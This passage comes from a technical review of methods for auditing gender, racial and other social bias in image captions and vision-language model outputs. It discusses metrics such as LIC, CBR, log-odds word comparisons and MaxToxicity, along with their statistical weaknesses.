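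A simple comparison of rates could mislead, because large objects in the middle of a picture are more likely to be worth mentioning. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, which estimates how several factors affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The factors were the size and position of every common object and the group of the largest person. They fitted the model 1,000 times for each type of object, each time on a random 70% of the pictures, and used the results to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the group's effect.

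The interval excluded zero for 23 object types in the gender comparison and 20 in the skin-tone comparison. VinVL's captions correctly mentioned dresses less often when the largest person was labelled male, and ties less often when that person was labelled female.

These totals may be no higher than chance would produce. A 95% interval excludes zero by accident about 5% of the time, which would be 25 times in 500 tests. But the study skipped types for which VinVL mentioned the object in nearly every picture or in almost none, and the paper does not report how many remained. If it tested 200, chance would produce about 10, and 23 would be strong evidence of some real differences. If it tested 450, chance alone would produce about 23.

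The intervals may also be too narrow, which would increase the number of accidental findings. The 1,000 random selections came from the same pictures and overlapped heavily, so their results would vary less than results from new pictures. An auditor could check this by randomly shuffling the gender labels, repeating the whole analysis many times, and counting how many types of object pass when no real link with gender exists.

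The "dress" examples are less convincing than the "tie" examples. In some of the "dress" pictures, a man stands in front and the dress belongs to someone in the background, and Wang and colleagues accept that the caption may be right to leave it out. In the "tie" pictures, the ties are in the foreground, and the captions mention them when the people in the foreground are labelled male but not when they are labelled female. Most of the people Wang, Bai and colleagues asked also saw ties as stereotypically male. Still, a few pictures cannot show that the difference holds in general.

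The study also tested whether captions left out the people in pictures where people filled more than 10% of the frame. VinVL's captions failed to mention darker-skinned people 1.1 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. In captions written by humans, the gap was 0.03 points, with a margin of 0.7. Neither gap is distinguishable from zero, though Wang and colleagues suggest that VinVL may be amplifying a harm.

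### Counting demeaning words

An auditor can search captions for demeaning words without looking at the picture, but words with several meanings cause false matches. Wang and colleagues therefore made three counts. The lower bound includes a word only if all its WordNet meanings are on a list of demeaning meanings, the estimate includes it if its most common meaning is, and the upper bound includes it if any of its meanings is. If the insulting meaning of "dog" were on the list, a caption about a dog in a park would count towards the upper bound only.

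| Captions containing a demeaning word | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL, COCO | 0 | 0 | 977 |
| Human, COCO | 13 | 58 | 2,492 |
| VinVL, Conceptual Captions | 7 | 28 | 613 |
| Human, Conceptual Captions | 11 | 37 | 662 |

(The paper prints "COCO" for both sets of human captions, but the second is evidently Conceptual Captions.)

The ranges are so wide that the estimates depend almost entirely on the choice of meaning. Even the most common meaning may be harmless in context. For example, one flagged caption describes a "crazy clown" holding a blank sign, but the person in the picture may be a clown.

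Human captions contained more demeaning words than VinVL's in both collections. Wang and colleagues think this is because people write more varied captions. Systems like VinVL learn to produce likely sentences, so they often give many pictures the same generic caption and rarely use unusual words, including insults.

Part of the difference in COCO arises because each picture has five human captions but only one from VinVL. Dividing the human estimate by five leaves about 12, which is still more than zero. In Conceptual Captions, where each picture has one of each, the estimates of 37 and 28 are close enough that the gap could be due to chance. That collection also excludes images with profane alt text, so its human captions are cleaner than ordinary web text.

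The number of captions matters even more for harms that depend on context. The researchers looked for captions that called Black men "boys", called women "girls", called Black people animals, or wrongly gave a Black person a weapon. They found 178 cases in the human captions for COCO and 27 in VinVL's. But COCO has five human captions per image, and dividing by five reduces the human figure to about 36, which removes most of VinVL's apparent advantage. VinVL's captions for Conceptual Captions contained 45 cases. Calling women "girls" was the most common problem, perhaps partly because the collections contain far more pictures of women than of Black people.

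### Human captions as the standard of truth

An audit that treats human captions as correct will miss any stereotypes that a model's captions share with them. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) showed that human captions do contain stereotypes. Flickr30K, which developers used to train early captioning models, has more than 30,000 images with five human descriptions each. Annotators were supposed to describe only what they could see, but for a picture of a woman and a man looking at each other, one wrote that the woman's boss was scolding her, and three others also assumed that the two were at work.

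van Miltenburg sorted these "unwarranted inferences" into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship, and status or occupation. People called dark-skinned strangers "African-American" wherever the picture came from, and assumed that an adult near children was their parent. Several of these categories match the attributes that Wang and colleagues later treated as not visible in principle.

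Collecting five descriptions does not solve the problem, because all five writers may make the same assumption. van Miltenburg suggested that training on several languages might make models rely less on the assumptions of one country. But *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found similar inferences in Dutch and German. For one picture of a woman with a baby, people writing in Dutch, English and German all suggested that she was the grandmother. Adding languages may remove unusual guesses but will not remove a stereotype that all the writers share.

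### Gendered words for people whose gender is unclear

Gender is simpler to test, because annotators can mark pictures in which they cannot tell a person's gender. If a caption of such a picture says "man" or "woman", the model has guessed. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 3,410 COCO pictures that annotators had marked "unsure", often because something hid the person or the person faced away. It compared these with 10,780 pictures in which the gender seemed clear, using half of each set for the final test.

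The bias rate is the percentage of captions that contain a gendered word. For pictures in which annotators could not tell the person's gender, LLaVA-1.5 had a bias rate of 36.2%, and the newer LLaVA-NeXT had a rate of 15.9%. In one of these pictures, LLaVA-1.5 described a skateboarder in a blue shirt and red hat as "a young man".

A model could reach a bias rate of zero by never using a gendered word. Lin and colleagues consider that a failure too, because they want captions to keep gender when it is visible. They therefore combine two quantities in a composite bias rate:

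CBR = √(BRn² + (BRe − BRe,base)²)

BRn is the bias rate for unclear pictures and BRe is the rate for clear ones. BRe,base is the model's rate for clear pictures before any attempt to reduce bias. A lower CBR is better. CBR rises when a change to the model alters how often it mentions gender in clear pictures.

BioPro is a method for reducing guesses about gender. It uses 5,000 pairs of generated pictures that are nearly identical except for the person's gender. For each pair, it subtracts the model's internal representation of one picture from that of the other, which leaves mainly the difference in gender. BioPro finds the main directions of these differences and removes them from the representation of a new picture, but only when the picture's gender signal is weak. The study compared this method with two versions of a plain instruction not to assign a gender when it is unclear.

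| Model and method | Unclear pictures (%) | Clear pictures (%) | CBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unchanged | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 |
| with instruction 1 | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 |
| with instruction 2 | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 |
| with BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, unchanged | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| with instruction 1 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| with instruction 2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| with BioPro | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |

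For LLaVA-1.5, BioPro lowered the rate for clear pictures by 11.5 points, so its CBR is √(23.0² + 11.5²), or about 25.7. BioPro has the best CBR on both models, but its lead depends on CBR giving equal weight to a point lost on clear pictures and a point gained on unclear ones. The instructions prevented more guesses, but they score worse because they also removed many gendered words from captions of clear pictures. An auditor who thinks captions should avoid gender altogether would prefer the second instruction. On LLaVA-NeXT, BioPro's overall improvement is less than one point.

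CBR treats the original model's rate for clear pictures as the target, although there is no evidence that 80% or 73% is the right rate. It counts any gendered word, so a caption that calls a woman a man still helps keep the rate near the target. It also doesn't record whether the guesses for unclear pictures are mostly "man" or mostly "woman", which an auditor needs to know to find a stereotype.

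The results also depend on which words count as gendered. *Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a common list of 28 words, from "man" and "his" to "waitress" and "hers", which omits words such as "guy" and "bride". It adds up the probabilities that a captioning model assigns to the listed words, which can reveal a preference for one gender even when the finished caption uses "person".

### Results from newer models

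Some newer models rarely guess a person's gender when the picture doesn't show it. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated about 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing workers who were faceless or covered up. A person checked each picture and discarded any with visible signs of gender. When the prompt was "Describe what this person is doing", Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 almost always gave gender-neutral answers.

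The fourth model was LLaVA-v1.6, which Lin and colleagues call LLaVA-NeXT. It used gendered words in about a quarter of its answers on average, but the rate ranged from zero for chefs and scientists to 80% for delivery drivers, where every gendered word was male. It also described 57% of the cleaners as male. An overall bias rate, such as the 15.9% in the BioPro study, can therefore hide much higher rates for some kinds of picture.

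The neutral answers may partly reflect the prompt, which already refers to the figure as "this person". When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked the models to guess "male or female" in one word, all four mostly chose male. They labelled 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only group that all four models labelled mostly female. A neutral caption is therefore weak evidence that a model has no default gender. The question did not allow a neutral answer, however, so the results do not measure how often real captions contain such guesses.

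Newer models also make few gender errors when the person's gender is clear. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six models on 1,065 COCO pictures of men and 1,065 of women. InternVL3.5 made the same number of errors for both groups, and Qwen3-VL made two more for men. Idefics3 had the largest gap, with 18 more errors for women.

Xiang and colleagues count a caption without gendered words as correct, so a model could avoid all errors by writing "person" every time. They therefore also measure a "reveal rate", the share of captions that mention gender, which is the same calculation as Lin and colleagues' bias rate. A caption that mentions gender may be accurate if the picture makes gender clear but is a guess otherwise, so the rate is hard to interpret without the human labels.

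A model with a small gender gap in its caption errors can have a large gap in another test. MiniCPM-o 2.6 made almost equal numbers of caption errors for men and women. But when Xiang and colleagues tested whether it favoured "his" or "her" after phrases such as "The doctor and", its error rate was 45 points higher for pictures of women. Phi-3.5-vision had similarly balanced captions, but its error rate in that test was 36 points higher for men. All these studies used fairly small open models, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

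A caption can also suggest gender without gendered words. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, asked 304 people in the United States how likely someone would be to use each of 316 physical attributes to describe a woman, a man or a non-binary person. They found that 53% of the attributes were significantly more associated with one gender than the others. Phrases such as "a chiseled jawline" are not on lists of gendered words, so replacing "man" with such a phrase in a caption would lower the bias rate even though many readers would still picture a man.

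## Comparing the words used for different groups

An auditor can also count every word in the descriptions of different groups and look for words that appear much more often for one of them, as *SoS* did. This method doesn't require a list of stereotypes to start from, but the differences it finds are not necessarily stereotypes.

### How Marked Personas works

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) applied this idea to text without images. They prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personas (descriptions of imaginary people) with instructions such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary), which combine into 15 groups. For each group, each model wrote 15 personas for each of six prompts, for a total of 2,700 across both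 models.

The method is named after markedness, the idea in linguistics that people mention some categories explicitly and leave out those they treat as the default. American texts, for example, often name a person's race unless the person is White. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose "White" and "man" as the unmarked groups and compared the others with them. A word counts as distinctive of Black personas if it is significantly more common in them than in White personas. For Black women, it must be significantly more common than in White personas and, separately, than in personas of men. The auditor must choose the defaults in advance, and a choice that suits American English may not suit another language or country.

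### A log-odds calculation

Dividing one count by another gives misleading results for rare words. If a word appears three times for one group and never for the other, the ratio is infinite, but three uses are very little evidence. Cheng and colleagues used a statistic that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008, the log-odds ratio with a prior:

log-odds = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

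z = log-odds / √(1/(a + p) + 1/(b + p))

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two groups' texts, and A and B are the total numbers of words. The prior works like adding extra text to each group, with p uses of the word in P words, matching its ordinary rate. This pulls the log-odds of rare words towards zero. *Marked Personas* bases the prior on the other texts in the dataset. Dividing the log-odds by their approximate standard error gives z, and a word counts as distinctive if z is above 1.96.

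In an invented example, captions of Mexican and Swedish market sellers contain 10,000 words each, and the prior adds 1,000.

| Word | Mexican captions | Swedish captions | Prior | Log-odds | z | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vibrant | 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.90 | 10.5 |
| sombrero | 18 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.61 | 2.52 | 25.0 |
| resilient | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.29 | 4.2 |
| smiling | 220 | 200 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

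For "vibrant", the log-odds are ln(32/10,968) − ln(12/10,988), or 0.98. The standard error is √(1/32 + 1/12), or 0.34, so z is 2.90. "Resilient" has twice the log-odds, but its z is too low to pass because the word is so rare. The z for "smiling" is also too low, because both groups' captions use the word at nearly the same rate.

The last column shows a different statistic, the log-likelihood ratio. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026) uses it to compare the attributes that vision-language models produce under two ways of framing a picture's subject. Ranking words by this ratio would put "sombrero" first, and the conventional cut-off of 3.84 would include "resilient". But if both groups' captions used "resilient" equally often, all three uses would still fall in the same group a quarter of the time by chance. The choice of statistic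 can therefore change which words an auditor reports, especially rare ones.

As with the object types in the VinVL study, some words will pass the cut-off by chance, about 2.5% of them, or 50 in a test of 2,000. The prior reduces that number, but repetition increases it because the formula treats every use of a word as separate evidence, even when five uses come from one long caption.

Other studies of model-written text suggest some safeguards. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) first tests whether a classifier can tell which group of library users an answer was written for. It looks for the words responsible only if the classifier succeeds, and highlights those that at least double or halve the odds that an answer was written for a given group. "Smiling" would fall short of that threshold however many captions the auditor collected.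 *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), which examines messages tailored to people's age and gender, counts categories of words instead of single words. This would let an auditor pool "resilient" with similar words that are also too rare to test alone, but someone has to decide which words belong in each category, so the method again depends on a list.

### What a stereotype lexicon missed

Cheng and colleagues also calculated what share of the words in their personas appeared on fixed, published lists of stereotypes about Black and White people. They did the same for texts from an earlier study, in which Black and White Americans described themselves and then did so again while imagining they were of the other race. By this measure, both models' personas were more stereotyped than the human texts.

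The texts written by people contained a wide range of the words on the list, but the models used only those that sound favourable or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "poor", "lazy", "violent" or "criminal". GPT-3.5 used more of the Black stereotype words for White personas than for Black ones, because it also described White men as tall and athletic. An auditor who relied on the list could have concluded that GPT-3.5 hardly stereotyped Black people.

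The word comparison found patterns that the list had missed. In GPT-4's personas, "strength" and "resilience" were distinctive of Black women, "petite" and "delicate" of Asian women, and "vibrant" and "curvaceous" of Latina women. Words such as "culture" and "heritage" distinguished several groups from White personas, whose distinctive words were mostly plain descriptions of appearance, such as "blue", "fair" and "blonde". In stories the models wrote, "martial arts" was distinctive of Asian characters.

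The study's main table contains no negative words, and a sentiment score would not have revealed a problem. On a scale from −1 to +1, GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. Cheng and colleagues argue that such praise can still do harm, citing research that links the image of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. That research concerns the stereotype in society, and the study did not test how readers react to the personas.

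Caption length can also distort sentiment scores. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found much higher scores in generated captions than in the original web text, and attributed the difference to length, because longer captions have more room for positive expressions. If a model writes longer captions for one group than for another, length may explain part of any gap in sentiment between them.

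*Marked Personas* gives little indication of how often captions contain these stereotypes. Its prompts specify only the group, so a model has to invent every other detail, whereas a captioning model has a photograph to describe. Some models also refuse this kind of prompt. For four of the six prompts, between 67% and 100% of ChatGPT's answers contained the phrase "language model", usually a sign of a refusal, so Cheng and colleagues analysed only its answers to the other two.

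### Distinctive words in descriptions of photographs

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) ran the same word comparison on image descriptions. They collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Midjourney, described each photograph 16 times, which gave 11,200 descriptions per model.

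Many of the distinctive words describe what happened to be in the photographs. "Laptop", "desk" and "dessert" were distinctive of Asian people, "bakery" and "books" of Hispanic people, and "pasta" and "wig" of White people. Gemini's lists include "embiid" and "nowitzki", the surnames of two basketball players. There are only ten photographs per combination, and the 16 descriptions of each photograph count as 16 pieces of evidence, so one picture of a lawyer beside a statue could put "statue" on a list. An auditor could prevent this by counting each photograph once.

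The word "statue" was distinctive of four models' descriptions of Asian people. All four models had described the same photographs, so the photographs are the most likely source of the pattern, and the agreement between models does not help rule them out.

The occupation words are better evidence of a stereotype. Huang and colleagues report that the models mostly linked "doctor" with men and "nurse" with women, although the collection has equal numbers of male and female doctors and nurses. The models may name an occupation more readily when it fits a stereotype. The uniforms and equipment may also have been clearer in some photographs than in others, which someone would have to check.

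A word can be distinctive of a group without being a stereotype. "Hijab" was distinctive of Middle Eastern people in the descriptions from all six models, and it is accurate if the photograph shows one. "Muslim" is an inference about religion, which a headscarf suggests but does not prove. The same statistic flags both words, so to separate them an auditor has to check the pictures, or apply a measure such as pointwise mutual information to pictures that differ only in the person shown.

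### LIC: guessing gender from the rest of the caption

Single words can miss a difference that is spread across a whole caption. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, therefore trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from the caption after they had hidden words such as "woman" and "his". If the classifier does better than chance, the remaining words carry information about gender. Their measure, Leakage for Image Captioning (LIC), shows whether a model's captions carry more of this information than human captions of the same pictures:

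1. Replace every gendered word on a list with the same placeholder, so that "A woman in a white dress" loses the word "woman".
2. In the human captions, also replace any word that the captioning model never uses. People have a larger vocabulary, which could otherwise give the classifier extra clues.
3. Train one classifier on the model's captions and another on the human captions, with equal numbers of pictures of men and women.
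4. Score both classifiers on captions that they did not see in training. A correct guess earns the classifier's confidence in it, and a wrong guess earns zero.
5. Subtract the human score from the model's score. A positive LIC means that the model amplifies bias.

Suppose a classifier guesses correctly on three captions, with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and wrongly on a fourth. Its score is (90 + 80 + 60 + 0) / 4, or 57.5. Hirota and colleagues give 25 as the score for unbiased captions, because a classifier with no clues would be right half the time with 50% confidence.

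They tested nine captioning models on pictures from COCO. The table shows four of them, with scores from two language models. One is an LSTM, a small network trained from scratch, and the other is BERT, a larger pre-trained model that they fine-tuned for the task.

| Captioning model | Gender errors (%) | Model score (LSTM) | Human score (LSTM) | LIC (LSTM) | LIC (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
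| NIC | 14.3 | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 | −0.8 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| NIC+Equalizer | 7.7 | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 | 7.3 |

With the LSTM, all nine models had a positive LIC. The human captions also scored far above 25, so a model that matched them would have an LIC of zero even though its captions still revealed a lot about gender.

Equalizer is a training method meant to reduce gender bias by making the model look at the person before it chooses a gendered word. It cut gender errors from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, so an audit that counted only gender errors would have recorded an improvement. Examples in the paper suggest that LIC rose because the model, after choosing a gender, tended to add words that go with it, such as "suit" and "tie" for men, even when the picture did not show them.

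Hirota and colleagues also hid parts of the pictures to find where the information came from. Hiding the object most closely associated with gender lowered OSCAR's score from 48.5 to 46.2, and hiding the person lowered it to 39.7. With both hidden, it was still 39.0. They conclude that the language component is a major source of bias. But the rest of the scene remained visible, and a baseball field or a kitchen can also give a classifier clues, so the experiment does not isolate the language component.

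For skin tone, LIC ranged from 4.5 to 8.6 with the LSTM. These results are less certain because the classifiers were tested on only 220 pictures, compared with 662 for gender.

### How the classifier and the masked words affect LIC

Hirota and colleagues describe LIC as robust because NIC had the lowest value and NIC+Equalizer the highest with every classifier they tried. But the choice of classifier changed whether NIC appeared to amplify bias. With adjusted BERT, NIC's LIC fell from 3.7 to −0.8, which would mean that it slightly reduces bias. BERT raised the score for the human captions by 8.5 points but the score for NIC's captions by only 4.0, perhaps because the people's varied wording gave it more clues.

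The scoring rule may add to the problem. A classifier that guessed at random but always with 90% confidence would score 45, well above the supposed unbiased value of 25. A higher score can therefore come from greater confidence as well as better guesses. Subtracting the human score removes this effect only if both classifiers are equally overconfident. Reporting plain accuracy alongside LIC would show how much confidence affects the score.

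Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, tested LIC more widely, with 13 captioning models and six classifiers trained from scratch. For gender, the standard deviation across classifiers was larger than the average LIC for 12 of the 13 models. It was more than 32 times the average for OSCAR, partly because OSCAR's average was close to zero. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about OSCAR by choosing a different classifier.

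LIC's results also depend on how it removes words from human captions. In an example from Nair and colleagues, captions about changing a tire and changing a diaper become identical if the captioning model uses neither "tire" nor "diaper", which removes a strong clue to gender for the classifier. When Nair and colleagues instead substituted the closest word that the model did use, such as "wheel" for "tire", the average score for human captions rose from 0.669 to as much as 0.711. Because LIC subtracts the human score, this increase would lower a model's result by about four points on a scale of 100.

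The list of masked gender words could have a similar effect. Hirota and colleagues' list includes "cowboy" and "pregnant" but omits "bride", "groom" and "businessman". A classifier can predict gender from "bride" almost without other clues. If 2% of otherwise unbiased captions contained such a word, the score would rise from 25 to about 26.5. This increase of about 1.5 points is small compared with NIC+Equalizer's LIC of 11.8 but large compared with some of the BERT results. Masking more words may also hide stereotypes that an auditor wants to find, such as "cowboy". Repeating the analysis with a shorter and a longer list would show how much the choice of words affects the score.

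LIC also cannot show whether gender influenced the objects mentioned in a caption or the objects influenced the gender. If a caption says that a woman is holding a knife, the model may have written "woman" because it detected a knife, or "knife" because it detected a woman. Nair and colleagues propose a measure called DBAC that assesses each direction separately by hiding either the gender words or the object words. By this measure, all 13 models showed less influence of gender on objects than the human captions did, while eight showed more influence of objects on gender. NIC+Equalizer showed slightly less influence of objects on gender than NIC did, but more influence of gender on objects.

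The finding about gender's influence on objects is hard to reconcile with the original study's LSTM results, in which LIC was positive for every model. DBAC multiplies the classifier's accuracy by how common the object words are, and it assumes that the other words in a caption contribute almost nothing. Nair and colleagues call DBAC the only reliable measure of its kind, but that assumption is a strong one for long captions with many adjectives. An auditor's conclusion about whether captioning models amplify bias depends partly on which measure the auditor chooses.

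### Longer captions reveal more about gender

A more detailed caption gives the classifier more information. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares COCO's short human captions with three sets of captions that language models had made more detailed.

| Captions | Average length (tokens) | Objects mentioned (%) | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11.3 | 42.6 | 0 |
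| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6 | 1.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4 | 14.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7 | 17.4 |

LIC was strongly correlated with the share of objects that the captions mentioned. The study concludes that more descriptive captions carry a greater risk of gender bias. But accurately mentioning a beard, a tie or a dress also makes gender easier to guess, so LIC could rise even if the extra detail contained no stereotypes. Four sets of captions are too few to separate the two explanations. A fairer test would compare the model's captions with human captions of similar length.

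Some of the extra detail was wrong, which is a more direct concern. About 21% of ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture. The visible objects that captions mentioned also varied with the gender of the person pictured, though not always as a stereotype would predict. For example, ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned visible handbags more often for men.

Predictability is therefore weak evidence of harm. Removing every clue to gender would bring LIC's scores down to chance, but would also remove details of clothing and hair that a blind reader may want to know about. A high LIC is a reason to find out which words the classifier relied on and check them against the pictures. Hirota and colleagues warn in the original LIC paper that a model may still be biased even when its LIC is zero.

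### How examples in the prompt shift gender errors

Comparisons between groups can also change with the prompt. Developers often show a vision-language model a few captioned example pictures before the picture they want described, a method called in-context learning. Xiang and colleagues tested how the gender of the people in those examples affects their six models. They again measured the gap between the error rates for men and women. Unlike the word comparisons above, this gap does not measure the use of attributes such as "delicate" or "resilient".

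Examples showing only one gender generally led to more errors about the other. After eight examples of men, Phi-3.5-vision got the gender wrong in 2.25% of COCO pictures of women, compared with 0.79% after eight examples of women. The difference is about 16 pictures out of 1,065. Five of the six models shifted in the expected direction after examples of men, and four did so after examples of women.

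The effect was much larger when the models had to choose between "his" and "her". In a test about workers and their equipment, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5 points higher for women than for men when it was given no examples. Eight examples of women reversed the bias, making the error rate 27.2 points higher for men. In a third task, answering questions about pictures, the examples barely changed the gap between men and women.

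Developers may introduce such a shift without meaning to. They often choose the examples most similar to the new picture. The pool of examples in this study had twice as many men as women, and for Phi-3.5-vision, choosing by similarity produced a gap about as large as using only examples of men. Standard measures of caption quality barely changed when the gap did, so they did not reveal the problem.

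Xiang and colleagues replaced the example photographs with generated pictures and kept the captions. This reduced the gap for three of the four models they tested, by at most 0.9 percentage points. Most of the models also mentioned gender less often, so Xiang and colleagues calculated the gap only for captions that did mention it. This rules out avoidance of the subject as the explanation for the smaller gap.

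## Experiments that change the person and keep the scene

Ordinary photographs make it hard to compare captions of different groups. Pictures of male and female doctors, for example, also differ in rooms, equipment and poses, and any of these may affect the caption.

In an invented example, an auditor has 100 photographs of male doctors, 60 of them in operating theatres, and 100 of female doctors, 30 of them in operating theatres. The model writes "surgeon" for 80% of the theatre pictures and none of the others, regardless of the doctor's gender. It therefore calls twice as many men as women surgeons (48 versus 24), even though gender had no effect on any caption.

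A counterfactual image set avoids this problem. Its pictures show nearly the same scene but differ in the apparent group of the person. If the captions also differ, the change of person is the most likely reason. Real photographs almost never come in such sets, but image generators can produce them.

### Making matching pictures

PAIRS is a small collection of this kind. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) used Midjourney to create 50 scenes in four versions each: one with a Black man, one with a Black woman, one with a white man and one with a white woman. They checked by hand that the versions matched. Many of the scenes are ambiguous, such as a person in hospital scrubs. All four models in the study tended to call the men in scrubs doctors and the women nurses. An unbiased model could decline to guess the person's job or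 give the same answer for every version.

The models showed no significant difference between Black and white people when asked to choose between a criminal and an innocent explanation of ten other scenes. But when they wrote descriptions and stories about a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime for the Black man, and none did for the white woman. In one model's text, written from the woman's point of view, the suit made her feel like "a hard worker and professional". A forced choice can therefore miss a stereotype that appears in free text. But this example uses only one picture of each person, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern.

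Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, automated the process. They started with prompts such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" and changed only the words for the group. An image generator often draws a different background when its prompt changes, even slightly. To limit this, they made Stable Diffusion share attention maps, which link words in the prompt to regions of the picture, across all the versions of a scene. They generated 5.4 million pictures, and software then removed sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures, poor matches to the prompt, and sets in which the intended groups were hard to recognise. About 3% survived, or 170,832 pictures in three kinds of set:

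- Race and gender: 12 pictures per set, covering six racial groups and two genders.
- Physical traits and gender: 10 pictures per set, covering people who look skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed.
- Physical traits and race: 30 pictures per set.

In a sample of 100 race-and-gender sets, 97.5% of the pictures matched their prompts. If the errors fell at random, about a quarter of the 12-picture sets would still contain at least one mistake. The last filter may also have favoured people who look typical of their group, because software recognises them most easily.

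Some larger collections do not keep the scene fixed. *VIGNETTE* (Raj, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 30 million paired images, made by generating people separately and placing them side by side. Two people who are both cooking may be in different kitchens, so the setting can again affect the answers.

### Six models and five prompts

Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used the 170,832 pictures to test what vision-language models write about people. Five of the models were open: BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-Gemma and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The sixth, GPT-4o, answered for only a sample of the pictures because of the cost. There were five main prompts, none of which mentioned the person's group:

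- Describe: describe the image in as much detail as possible.
- Backstory: write a backstory for this character.
- Pretend: pretend to be this person and describe yourself.
- Characteristics: give five keywords for the person's characteristics.
- Personality: give five keywords for the person's personality traits.

Only the first prompt asks for a caption. Each open model answered it three times per picture, so about 2.6 million of the study's 57 million responses are captions written without further instructions. Most of the other responses answer prompts that encourage the model to go beyond what the picture shows.

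### MaxToxicity

The study's main measure uses toxicity scores from Perspective API, which run from 0 to 1. For each set of pictures:

MaxToxicity = highest toxicity score in the set − lowest toxicity score in the set

The table gives the mean for three of the models, followed by the 90th percentile, which one set in ten exceeds.

| Type of set | Model | Describe | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
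| Race and gender (12 pictures) | BakLLaVA | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.30 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.22 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.13 |
| Physical traits and gender (10 pictures) | BakLLaVA | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.40 |
| | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.39 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.18 |
| Physical traits and race (30 pictures) | BakLLaVA | 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.31 / 0.47 |
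| | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.25 / 0.43 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.25 |

Toxicity varied little within sets when the models wrote plain captions. It varied much more when they had to sum up a person in five keywords, so the high values are weak evidence about ordinary captioning.

Even a model that treats everyone alike would have a MaxToxicity above zero. Suppose a model writes rude answers to a random 1% of pictures, regardless of who is in them. Rude answers score 0.5 and all others score 0.

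| Pictures in the set | Sets with a rude answer | Mean MaxToxicity | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.010 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.048 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.4% | 0.057 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.130 | 0.5 |

The mean rises with the number of pictures because a larger set is more likely to include a rude answer. The 90th percentile jumps from 0 to 0.5 once more than a tenth of the sets include one, although real scores would rise more smoothly. The 30-picture sets also have the highest values in the study, probably in part because they are larger. Size does not explain every difference, though, since LLaVA-1.5 13B had a higher mean for the 10-picture sets than for the 12-picture sets with the Characteristics prompt.

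This problem affects many measures of disparity. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined the measures that researchers use to summarise how a model's performance varies across groups. They found that random error makes every one of them too high on average, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

expected variance = true variance between groups + average variance from random error

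An auditor can estimate the second term and subtract it. No such formula exists for the range, the difference between the maximum and the minimum, but an auditor could measure the noise by having the model answer about the same picture 12 times. If pictures of 12 different people give a larger range on average than 12 answers about one picture, the excess comes from differences between the pictures.

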